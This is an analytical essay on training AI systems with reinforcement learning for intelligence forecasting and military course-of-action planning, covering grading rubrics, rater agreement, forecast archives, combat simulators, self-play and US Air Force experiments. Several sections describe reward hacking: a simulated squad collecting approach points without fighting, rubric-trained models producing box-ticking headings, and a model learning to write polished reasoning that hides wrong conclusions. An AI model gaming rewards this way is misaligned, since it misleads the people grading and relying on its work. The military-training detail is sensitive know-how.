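| Intention: to frighten the neighbour | The leader, who may lie or have a change of mind | Perhaps never |
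| What comes next: no attack | Anyone who follows the news | Six months |

Even a factual question can be impossible to settle until after a war. In October 2002 American agencies produced an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, but US inspectors could not search the country freely until after the invasion the next year.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) sorted 3,881 judgments from Canadian intelligence reports. About 60% were plain forecasts, 15% were forecasts with a condition attached ("if X happens, Y is likely"), and 25% were explanations. Training on outcomes could therefore cover at most about three-fifths of these judgments.

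### Secret outcomes and successful warnings

An intelligence service that finds no trace of a secret weapons programme can't tell whether none exists or it looked in the wrong places. If it labels the case "no programme" and trains a model on that label, the training rewards the model for missing whatever the service missed.

Even when everyone can see the outcome, it may be a poor measure of a forecaster's judgment. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) imagine a forecasting question on whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. No clash occurs, so forecasters who gave low probabilities score well. But the two sides may have come so close to a battle that one nervous junior officer could have started it, in which case the forecasters who gave higher probabilities understood the situation better. They add that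 decades may pass before anyone knows how hard such a question was.

Warnings cause a different problem, because a good one can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance of an attack, the government reinforces the border, and the attacker gives up. The analyst's Brier score for that forecast is 0.64, while a colleague who noticed nothing and said 10% gets 0.01, where lower is better.

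A large archive doesn't average this out. Imagine 100 past crises with the same warning signs. Without a government response, 80 would have ended in an attack, but the government responded every time and only 10 did. A model trained on these cases learns to predict a 10% chance of attack from those signs, and its scores will be excellent as long as the government keeps responding. If ministers start to rely on this forecast and do nothing, the chance goes back to 80%. Real governments ignore some warnings, and those cases would be valuable for training, but they are likely to be the ones where the evidence looked weakest.

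### A rubric the US government has already written

When nobody can check the conclusion, a trainer can still grade the analyst's reasoning. The United States has official criteria for this in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The directive sets out nine "tradecraft standards" for written analysis and requires every agency to evaluate its own reports against them. A state with a similar system would have both a list of criteria and past evaluations to train a grader on.

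| Standard, in plain words | What a program could check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Describe how good the sources are | Every claim cites a report that exists | Whether the source deserves belief |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Approved probability terms | Whether the reasons justify the probability |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Labels are present | Whether the labels are right |
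| Consider alternative explanations | Very little | Whether the alternatives are serious ones |
| Be relevant to the reader and address implications | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Argue clearly and logically | A main message comes first | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Explain any change from earlier analysis | Stated probabilities differ from the last report | Whether the explanation is the real one |
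| Make accurate judgments | Forecasts with a date, once it has passed | Everything else |
| Use visual material where it helps | A chart is present | Whether it helps |

The rules on uncertainty are the easiest to check automatically. ODNI prescribes seven probability bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%), with one alternative term for each. It also forbids analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, so a program with a word list could reject "we have high confidence that an attack is likely". The bands are also narrow enough for scoring. "Likely" covers 55–80%, so a trainer who treats it as 67.5%, the midpoint, is off by at most 12.5 percentage points, which adds at most 0.016 to the average Brier score.

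Citations are another good candidate for automatic checking, since language models sometimes invent sources. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing ask, as an open research question, how anyone could verify that a model's work is objective, politically independent and traceable to its sources. A program can do a good deal to check traceability, but objectivity and political independence have no obvious automatic test.

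### How far human raters agree

ODNI turned the nine standards into a detailed rating scale with several levels for each. Van Gelder (2019) pointed out in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound* that the document does not appear to be public. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested the scale by having 15 people use it to grade 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. The raters held or were studying for research degrees, mostly in the humanities, and had experience of marking essays, but they were not analysts. They trained on sample reports for two hours, until they seemed to share an understanding of the scale, and then graded alone. The team left out the standard on explaining change because the invented problems had no earlier reports.

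The measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports. The last column below is calculated from those figures. It assumes that raters' errors follow a bell curve and that the "right" order of two reports is the one a very large panel would give.

| Raters averaged | Intraclass correlation | Two random reports put in the right order |
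|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 78% |
| 15 | 0.90 | 90% |

Marcoci and colleagues call a single rater's reliability poor and recommend using at least three. With three raters, dropping the standard on visual material, which raters applied very inconsistently, improved reliability almost as much as adding three more raters. The researchers expect real intelligence problems to be harder to grade than their invented ones, though experienced assessors might be more consistent.

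Raters would have a harder job in training. The 64 reports came from junior analysts, software developers and people recruited through Facebook, working alone or in teams, so quality varied a lot. In reinforcement learning, the rater compares several attempts by one model at one problem. If the quality of those attempts varied half as much as in the 64 reports, a single rater would get the order right only about 62% of the time. But a rater's strictness wouldn't affect the result if the same person marked the whole group, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

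Noisy grading also wastes computation. When eight attempts are equally good, an exact grader gives them equal scores and the model's weights don't change, but a noisy grader gives them different scores and the optimiser reinforces whichever attempts happened to score higher. These random updates mostly cancel out over many groups, but a state under a compute cap can't easily spare the computation they use.

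Marcoci's raters each graded about 16 reports a day, far too few to cover a whole training run. But having three raters grade each of 5,000 sample reports would take about four person-years. An agency could manage that and use the grades to train or test a model that grades the rest.

### What the raters' scores reward

A fault in the scale is a bigger worry than random error, because it pushes every score in the same direction and adding raters won't average it away. Marcoci's raters complained of "box-ticking". One felt that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the author did it badly. Another recalled a report that scored very well for its clear message without addressing the question. Models trained on medical rubrics began producing more headings and placeholder lists, which nobody had intended, and training on this scale seems to risk the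 same result.

The scale can also penalize reports for attempting an explanation. According to one rater, a report that stated a probability without explaining it earned "fair", while one that explained it wrongly lost marks. A model trained on such scores would learn to leave out its explanations.

The standard on accuracy has three levels, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", so the top mark goes to a judgment stated without conditions, whether or not it is true. Raters can hardly score truth when they don't know the outcome. Used as a reward, this standard would train a model to sound definite. Scores on it correlated only weakly with scores on the other standards, at 0.19, compared with 0.38 to 0.53 for the standards on sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, relevance and argument.

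### Does better reasoning mean better answers?

Consistent raters could still be measuring the wrong thing, and Marcoci and colleagues leave open whether highly rated reports are more often correct. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that tradecraft norms came from the common sense of prestigious insiders, with little scientific testing, and may even be lowering the quality of analysis.

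Court cases offer a partial test of whether good grades for reasoning go with correct answers, because a judge eventually rules. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had people grade a model's reasoning about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The grades were almost unrelated to whether the model had predicted the ruling correctly. The study was small and nearly all the grades were high, so any relationship would have been hard to detect. The result still gives some reason to doubt that graded reasoning can substitute for outcomes.

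In the same study, model judges' scores correlated only weakly with the average score from three human graders, at 0.16 to 0.33. Judges did somewhat better on research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best judge, GPT-5-Thinking, picked the same plan as the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time. Its kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44. A majority vote of three different models did no better than the best of them, so pooling models may not help the way pooling people does.

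*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports much closer agreement between human raters and a model judge on the written reasoning behind forecasts of real events, which is nearer to intelligence work. Over 94% of the human ratings on a five-point scale were within one point of the model's. But this test is lenient, because a judge that gave every piece of reasoning a 4 would be within one point of any human who gave a 3, 4 or 5.

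### What a Canadian archive shows

Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for senior officials. In reports from March 2005 to December 2011, his analysts attached a numerical probability to each forecast in the internal version, while the finished version used only words such as "very unlikely". Experts from outside the division later recorded what had happened. About two-fifths of the judgments in the reports received a usable score.

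| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments by 15 analysts | 3,881 |
| Forecasts without a condition | 2,315 |
| Precise enough to carry a number | 1,943 |
| Clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Individual forecasts with complete records | 1,514 |

The analysts forecast well. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who always states the overall frequency of the events, and 94% of their forecasts fell on the correct side of 50%. Counting the vaguely worded forecasts as 50% guesses raised the score only to 0.097. Their main fault was underconfidence. A formula that made every forecast more extreme reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes warn against applying the formula to another agency's forecasts without studying them first, but a state should try a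 correction this cheap before it pays for training.

Tetlock and Mellers objected that the questions may have been easy. About 96% of the forecasts were for less than a year ahead, and over half scored 0 or 0.01, which requires a forecast to be both correct and nearly certain. The experts rated the questions' difficulty afterwards, when the answers may have seemed more obvious than they had been.

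*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), a larger follow-up with 3,622 forecasts, found some evidence against this. Judgments that analysts had highlighted as most important were as accurate as the rest, and forecasts close to 0% or 100% were worse than more cautious ones at separating events that happened from events that didn't. But 1,609 of the forecasts (44%) were too vague to score.

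Easy questions are of little use for training, even if the analysts deserve full credit for answering them, because a capable model's attempts will all get nearly the same score. Half of an archive like this one might therefore be useless for training.

The number of forecasts is still encouraging. Fifteen analysts produced about as many scored forecasts as AlphaBet had events to train on, or about 15 per analyst per year. An agency with a thousand analysts who kept the same records would add 15,000 a year. It would also have the secret reports available on each date, which the model needs as evidence. The Canadian government published the scores as open data in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2020), but the fields it lists are things like the probability, the outcome and the analyst's experience. An outsider couldn't train a forecaster on the scores without the questions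 and the intelligence behind them.

Few agencies seem to have such an archive. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy. In *Policy Options*, Mandel attributed this partly to the time it takes to follow up old forecasts.

### The CIA's use of AI, and who does the grading

The CIA has begun to automate some of this work. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in April 2026 that it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and describes a report with no human involvement. The episode is evidence that the agency is willing to try this, but neither account gives the report's subject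 or assesses its quality, so they don't show how well a model can do the work.

Ellis's plan for AI "coworkers" is more relevant to training. He said they would help draft key judgments and "compare drafts against tradecraft standards". A tool that makes that comparison is a rubric grader. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, has worked on something similar in its *REASON* programme, which aims to suggest evidence and reasoning to analysts as they write reports. According to an account in HSToday, the software should also point out the strengths and weaknesses of a draft's argument. If an agency logged which comments its analysts accepted, it would collect training data for a better grader during ordinary work.

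Whoever controls the grader decides what counts as good analysis. In February 2026, according to a CIA press release (CIA, 2026), director John Ratcliffe ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised because he said they fell short of standards for tradecraft and political independence. He released three of them, which dated from 2015 to 2021. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) examined one of the three, about women in white supremacist violence, and argued that its analysis was strong and that the retractions themselves suggest politicisation. A model trained on such verdicts would learn the preferences of whoever issued them. An authoritarian government might have even less reliable past grades, because its analysts have more reason to fear giving unwelcome news.

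### Is accuracy measurable "for the first time"?

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay by practitioners building AI-based analysis systems, claims that AI makes analytic accuracy measurable "for the first time in history". Under their scheme, analysts record each judgment as structured data when they make it, along with their sources and the weight they gave each one. Nobody may revise the record afterwards, and the system scores the judgment as outcomes become known. When a forecast fails, the analyst can trace the failure to a particular source or assumption.

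The historical claim is wrong, since Barnes was measuring accuracy two decades ago by having people write down numbers and check them later. Accuracy could also be measured for reports without numbers. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) built on a method in which readers infer a probability from a report's wording, though their own opinions may well affect what they infer. Reluctance was part of the obstacle. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman describe many people in the American agencies as resisting accuracy measurement and preferring critical review.

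AI could plausibly do much to reduce the labour of measurement, which Mandel thought put agencies off. A model could extract forecasts from old reports, flag the ones too vague to score and search for what happened next. It couldn't discover what a foreign leader privately intended, or how a crisis would have ended without the warning. The essay is more careful about results than about history. It doesn't claim that its system makes analysts more accurate, and it acknowledges that it has yet to show a long track record.

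They also leave the judgment itself to people, because a model's account of its reasoning may not accurately show why it reached its conclusion. This is a serious objection to rewarding written reasoning. A model could reach an answer for bad reasons and then learn to write the sourced, balanced and well-organised argument that earns full marks, which would make its mistakes harder for a reader to spot.

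An agency with an archive like Canada's could test its rubric before training on it. Several raters would use the rubric to grade the reasoning behind old forecasts without knowing the outcomes, and the agency would then check whether the forecasts with higher grades were more accurate. If they clearly were, the agency would have some reason to trust the rubric on explanations and intentions that no one can check. If grades and accuracy were unrelated, training on the rubric would probably improve little beyond the presentation of the agency's reports.

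## A combat simulator as the grader: the AGAMOTTO experiment

Unlike an intelligence assessment, a military plan can be tested in simulation before anyone acts on it. A combat simulator is a program that moves imaginary soldiers across a digital map and calculates who sees, shoots and hits whom. It can grade a plan in minutes instead of years, and a trainer can rerun the same battle as often as necessary.

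Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a small experiment of this kind at the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point. AGAMOTTO is a prototype for leaders of small units, who may have only a few hours to turn an order into a plan. It takes the positions and routes a leader has entered in TAK, a map application widely used by US forces, and recreates them in a simulator called RIDE. One mode plays out the leader's plan in the simulator, and the other uses reinforcement learning to search for a better course of action (a plan option that specifies who does what, where and when).

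In the test, a friendly squad fought an enemy squad in a digital copy of a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. Each squad had about ten soldiers with small arms. The friendly squad had to destroy the enemy squad as a fighting force. Corbett allowed six hours for training, to match planning times at this level, and used a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, since a unit in the field might have nothing better. The simulator ran at 50 times normal speed.

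The experiment trained a small control policy, not a language model. The policy is a network that picks the squad's next action from the three coordinates of the squad's position and the three of its objective. It started with random movements and none of the tactical knowledge that a language model picks up from text. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well a language model would learn from a simulator. They are better evidence about the grader, because a language model trained on the same rewards would earn points for the same behaviour.

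### Points for approaching the enemy

Corbett set the rewards by hand.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy unit destroyed (ends the attempt) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (ends the attempt) | −5 |
| One enemy killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |

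An attempt also ends, without any further reward or penalty, after 5,000 steps.

The squad gets partial credit for approaching the enemy because it would hardly ever meet them by wandering at random over a large map. If it makes one decision per step, it can earn 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 points by approaching at every step and never firing a shot, though Corbett does not calculate this total. Killing all ten enemies without a loss earns 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 9.5 points, plus any rewards collected on the way.

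The squad can earn points without making progress. If it alternates steps forward and back, it earns 2,500 × 0.002 = 5 points and loses 2,500 × 0.0008 = 2, for a net gain of 3. It can earn more by stepping straight back and returning at a slant, because each slanting step gains less ground but still earns the full 0.002. A reward proportional to the distance gained or lost would close this loophole, since any round trip would then earn nothing.

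In the baseline run, the squad averaged 7.75 points per attempt over the second half of training. It killed no enemies and lost no soldiers. Without a kill, it could earn points only by moving closer to the enemy. If every attempt lasted the full 5,000 steps and the squad hit no obstacles, about 84% of its decisions moved it closer. Corbett doesn't report its paths, so it may have been circling, stuck, or still on its way when the attempt ended.

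### Five runs and one kind of success

To find the cause, Corbett changed one setting at a time.

| Run | Average reward | Minutes of training | Enemies killed per attempt | Friendly losses per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 229 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations | 8.20 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller updates to the policy | 1.77 | 209 | 0 | 1 |
| Learning from shorter stretches of experience | 8.66 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
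| No rewards or penalties for individual deaths | 2.04 | 211 | 1 | 0.5 |

All five runs finished within six hours, and the rewards levelled off, as expected when training works. But the only run with any enemy deaths scored 2.04, less than the highest-scoring run, which had none. The comparison is slightly unfair because the run that scored 2.04 earned nothing for individual kills. If the table counts single soldiers, however, applying the usual rewards and penalties would add only 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 points. Corbett gives one result for each setting, so the smaller differences between runs may be luck.

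Corbett's explanation is that the policy settled early on a local optimum, a strategy that beats any slight variation on it but is worse than some very different one. The rewards make this likely. A squad that dies without killing anyone loses 5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10 points, while a perfect victory earns 9.5. If every fight ended in one of these two ways, the squad would have to win more than 51% of them to average a positive score, and a policy that is still learning will lose most of its fights. Avoiding combat is therefore better at first, but a policy that does so never gets the practice it would need to win.

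Distance makes the problem worse. The learning algorithm discounts a reward by 1% for each decision before it, so a reward 100 decisions away counts for 37% of its value and one 1,000 decisions away for about 0.004%. From most of the map, the discounted reward for victory is close to zero, so the policy learns almost entirely from the reward for the next step forward.

Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably not enough to generate plans in the time a small unit has. That may be right, but the experiment tested only one algorithm. It also changed the mission rewards in only one of the five runs, and the squad killed someone only in that run, so other rewards might have worked better. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) gives the conclusion some wider support, citing several studies in which reinforcement learning worked in small combat simulations but often performed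 poorly in larger ones.

### Starting from the leader's own plan

Corbett proposes starting the search from the leader's existing plan and discusses two ways to do so. One is generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a second network to distinguish the leader's moves from the policy's, and rewards the policy for moves that the second network misclassifies as the leader's. This method ignores the mission rewards, so at best it would reproduce the leader's plan.

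Corbett prefers advantage-weighted actor-critic, which uses the mission rewards to decide how strongly the policy should imitate each recorded action. The weight is e^(A/λ), where A estimates how much better the action is than the policy's average from the same position, and λ controls how sharply the weights differ. With λ = 1, an action one point better than average gets a weight of 2.7, and an action one point worse gets 0.37. The policy can copy the good parts of the leader's plan and improve on the rest.

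Corbett has tested neither method. Starting from the plan should at least bring the squad into contact with the enemy, so that it could learn from fighting. But the second method would use the same rewards, so the squad could still collect points by approaching without attacking.

The best evidence for starting from human examples comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft II, a computer game in which players build armies and command hundreds of units in real time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained several simplified versions that used recorded human games in different ways. The table gives their Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength on which a program that never acts scores 0.

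| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, reinforcement learning only | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

When trained without human games, reinforcement learning produced a weaker player than the game's "very easy" computer opponent, which is rated 418. A player chooses among up to 10²⁶ actions at each step and takes thousands of them before learning who has won. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge is almost zero.

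Starting AlphaStar from imitation wasn't enough either, since reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. The gains were larger when training also kept the system close to human play. For AGAMOTTO, this suggests that the leader's plan should guide the search throughout training, not just at the start. But a leader has only one plan, whereas AlphaStar learned from a large public collection of games. A language model would start with more knowledge, because it has been trained on a great deal of writing about how people fight, even if it has never given orders in this simulator.

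### What the simulator leaves out

In RIDE as Corbett used it, soldiers can't enter buildings, send scouts ahead, fly drones or call for artillery. They move in fixed formations, and the prototype has no vehicles, aircraft or weather. Corbett calls the results "shallow, but not necessarily useless", because the simulator can still estimate how long a move will take or at what range a fight will start. This is a fair assessment when a leader is replaying a plan, because the leader knows what the simulator leaves out and can allow for it.

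Simulator errors do more harm in training because training searches for whatever scores highest, including plans that score well only because the simulator is wrong. If simulated defenders can't take cover in houses, an attack through the village will look safer than it is, and the policy will learn to choose it. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real results the sim-to-real gap.

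The danger grows with the number of plans searched. Suppose that every plan for a battle has a 50% chance of success, and that the simulator's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points, too high for some plans and too low for others. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best-looking of 100 plans will appear to have about a 75% chance of success, and the best-looking of 10,000 about 88%. Either plan would actually succeed half the time. If plans differ in real quality as much as the simulator errs, about half of the winner's apparent lead is real. Searching is then worthwhile, but the plan it finds will still be worse than its score suggests. An error that raises every plan's score equally doesn't change the ranking.

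A simulator's errors about enemy behavior are probably the hardest to remove. According to *IFPV* (2026), simulations that check military plans usually derive their outcomes from preset physical models, rules of engagement and scripts for how units behave. Engineers can measure a rifle's range, but the script for an enemy commander is a guess, and a policy trained against the script learns to beat that guess.

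*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, 2026) shows how much the opponent's behaviour can matter. Across 50 invented scenarios, the friendly side won 92% of the simulated wargames, but only 82% when the enemy could draw eight possible responses and choose the best. An enemy with more options might have lowered the win rate further. A synthetic formula scores the plans, so neither percentage indicates how a real plan would do.

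A state could reduce these errors by testing each plan in several simulators built by different teams, varying the guesses about the enemy, and rewarding only plans that do well throughout. This wouldn't help with factors that all the simulators leave out. Officers reading a written plan might notice such gaps, but grading would then rely on their opinion again. Biologists who use simulated cells as graders face a similar problem.

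### Games, where the simulator is the real task

AlphaStar did not face this gap, because it trained in StarCraft II and then played people in the same game, on the official server and under the same rules. It finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, while the version trained only by imitation finished above 84%. Training took 44 days with 32 processors for each of twelve agents, or about 405,000 hours of processor time. That is four times the total for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, though on different chips.

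AlphaStar also needed no scripted opponent, because it learned by self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself and so faces stronger opponents as it improves. Simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as when a rock-paper-scissors player switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained a "league" that included past versions of the system and agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. They caution that the matches against people didn't measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who could play it repeatedly and study its habits, as a wartime enemy would try to do.

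Self-play in a combat simulator would give a state an enemy that adapts, which is better than a scripted one. But both sides would be adapting to the simulator. If simulated soldiers can't take cover in houses, neither side will learn to defend one, so the winning plan won't have been tested against a defended house.

### Language models that play against themselves

Self-play might help a state in another way, if a language model that practises simple games became better at strategy in general. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, and a negotiation over resources that the two players value differently. One model plays both sides, and a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The trainer subtracts the average past score for that game and side from each new score. If the first player averages +0.2, its wins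 count as +0.8 and its losses as −1.2, so the model isn't rewarded for the advantage of moving first. When the team left out this step, the models stopped writing out their reasoning.

One of Liu and colleagues' experiments is directly relevant to scripted enemies. They trained a model against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its general reasoning improved less than with self-play. They infer that the model had learned to exploit that particular opponent's weaknesses.

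They measured transfer with eight tests of mathematics and academic knowledge.

| Model | Average before | Average after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% |

The two Qwen models, which had no post-training, gained about ten points each, while the other two, which were already post-trained, gained two points or less. Yin and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained models on mathematics. In both cases, the smaller gains are the better guide to how much a stolen frontier model would improve with this kind of training.

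Even the large gains may be fragile. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base. By their figures, the average score on the same eight tests rose from 33.1% to 37.5% with training. That is less than half the original improvement, and half of the smaller gain came from one test of quantitative science. They were presenting a rival method, and some of the tests have only 30 or 40 questions, so the comparison isn't decisive.

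Feng and colleagues think that rewarding only the result teaches the model too many rules of thumb that are useless outside the game, such as "King beats Queen". Their method has GPT-4 judge how general the model's reasoning is, and gives a win more weight when the reasoning would apply elsewhere. This raised the average to 43.3%, but it again relies on a model as judge, which a game with a clear winner was supposed to make unnecessary.

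In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of whether games are needed at all. They first trained a small model to imitate the reasoning that a larger one, Qwen3-32B, wrote either while playing games or while solving other problems. They then added self-play.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on 13 reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitation, problems other than games | 60.8% |
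| Imitation, SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| Imitation, a wide range of generated games | 62.5% |
| Imitation, generated games, then self-play | 64.9% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model, and SPIRAL's games were no better for imitation than ordinary problems. For Mistral-Nemo, one of the four models, ordinary problems worked better than games by 5.8 points. Self-play on the generated games added 0.3 to 2.8 points after imitation across the four models. A state that had stolen the best model would have no larger one to imitate, so it would get only the small gain from self-play.

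With the amount of training text held constant, increasing the number of game families from four to 23 raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. A state training a model on simulated battles would therefore probably do better with many different scenarios than with one village repeated thousands of times. Li and colleagues had a language model write their games, had a second model program each game again from the same description, and discarded the game if the two versions gave different results. This catches programming errors, but two programs based on the same mistaken description of combat would give the same results.

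None of these studies tested whether a model that had practised games wrote better military plans. To train a model directly on military planning, a state could have it write plans and let simulated soldiers carry them out, using the outcome of each battle to grade one rollout. At 50 times normal speed, a half-hour fight takes 36 seconds. SPIRAL's training used about 51,000 samples, and that many battles would take about 510 hours on one computer or five hours on a hundred computers. Fighting each battle ten times to average out luck would take about two days on the hundred computers. Checking the simulator against real combat would be much slower, because live exercises produce few results and involve no real enemy, and records of past battles cover only the plans that commanders chose.

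## Air force plans judged by officers

A trainer who doesn't trust a simulator could ask officers to judge the plans instead. In 2025 the US Air Force compared plans from software with plans from military staff in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). None of the published accounts mentions reinforcement learning or compares a tool before and after training, so the results can't show how much training adds, but they are more useful as evidence about grading plans.

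### DASH-2: fast plans with small faults

In the second experiment, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software that matched weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that a tool produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes. That makes the tool about 400 times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiments, is quoted as saying 16 times in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026).

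Some of the plans wouldn't have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor but didn't account for cloud. A tired officer could easily miss a fault like that.

The official account is more favorable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was as accurate as the human teams. Both accounts could be right if the staff made as many mistakes as the software. Henley adds that one change to one tool's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so at least two-thirds of that tool's bad recommendations had a single cause. Two of the tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 per problem, so one missing rule can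 invalidate many plans before anyone notices.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

The third experiment, in September 2025, set broader problems for personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain, such as rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged or protecting a disabled ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human planners' plans. The human planners took about 19 minutes per plan, while the tools took less than a minute.

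Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Most participants knew air operations but had to plan across air, sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual data and networks.

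The human planners and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages for its software, so some of the 97% is due to the people who did this preparation. The 97% is also the best tool's score, compared with the overall figure for the human planners. The Air Force didn't publish the other tools' scores.

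Weather got little attention in DASH-3. The simulation couldn't fully represent it, so staff announced airfield closures and delays themselves. Faults like the one involving the infrared weapon in DASH-2 may therefore have had fewer chances to appear.

The result still has some value despite these caveats, since people at war also face unfamiliar problems while tired. It suggests that software with well-prepared data can quickly produce plans that evaluators accept. It doesn't show whether the software would beat experienced staff working on their own systems. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in developing an executable plan. A participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "80% solutions".

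The Air Force held further experiments in 2026. After one in May, Ohlund again reported faster decisions but said the data analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). A later experiment used government-owned software that runs competing companies' tools in a single test environment (Executive Gov, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). A state with such an environment would already have part of what it needs for training, because it could give many versions of a model the same problem and record every plan.

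Reinforcement learning would also need a finer score than "viable". If a model produced viable plans 97% of the time, all eight plans in a group would pass with probability 0.97⁸, or 78%, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. At the human planners' 48%, fewer than 1% of groups would all pass or all fail. So a pass-or-fail rating could teach a mediocre planner much more than a good one. To train a good planner further, officers would have to choose the best of several workable plans. The published accounts of DASH-3 leave out who rated the plans, what criteria they used, and how often they agreed, even on whether a plan was viable.

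### The parts of a plan a program can check

Officers don't need to spend time on everything.

| Question about a plan | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Can each aircraft get there and back on its fuel? | Arithmetic on distance and consumption |
| Does everything arrive on time? | Arithmetic on speeds and the schedule |
| Does any aircraft or crew have two tasks at once? | A search for overlaps |
| Will the equipment work in the forecast weather? | A look-up, once someone has entered the rule |
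| How will the enemy react? | An officer's guess, or a simulated opponent |
| How will allies, neutral countries and the public respond? | An expert's guess |
| Will the plan win? | Fighting, and then only for the plan that was chosen |

The first three checks are as easy to run as checking a sum. A program can reject a plan that puts one tanker aircraft in two places 900 kilometres apart within half an hour, because the aircraft would have to fly at 1,800 kilometres an hour. The fourth check is just as easy to run, but somebody has to think of it first. Claude said that two weeks hadn't been long enough to build in all the checks and balances.

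A check also depends on accurate data. The DASH-3 briefing included the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. If such a number is wrong, a program that uses it to check plans will consistently approve bad ones, and training will produce more of them.

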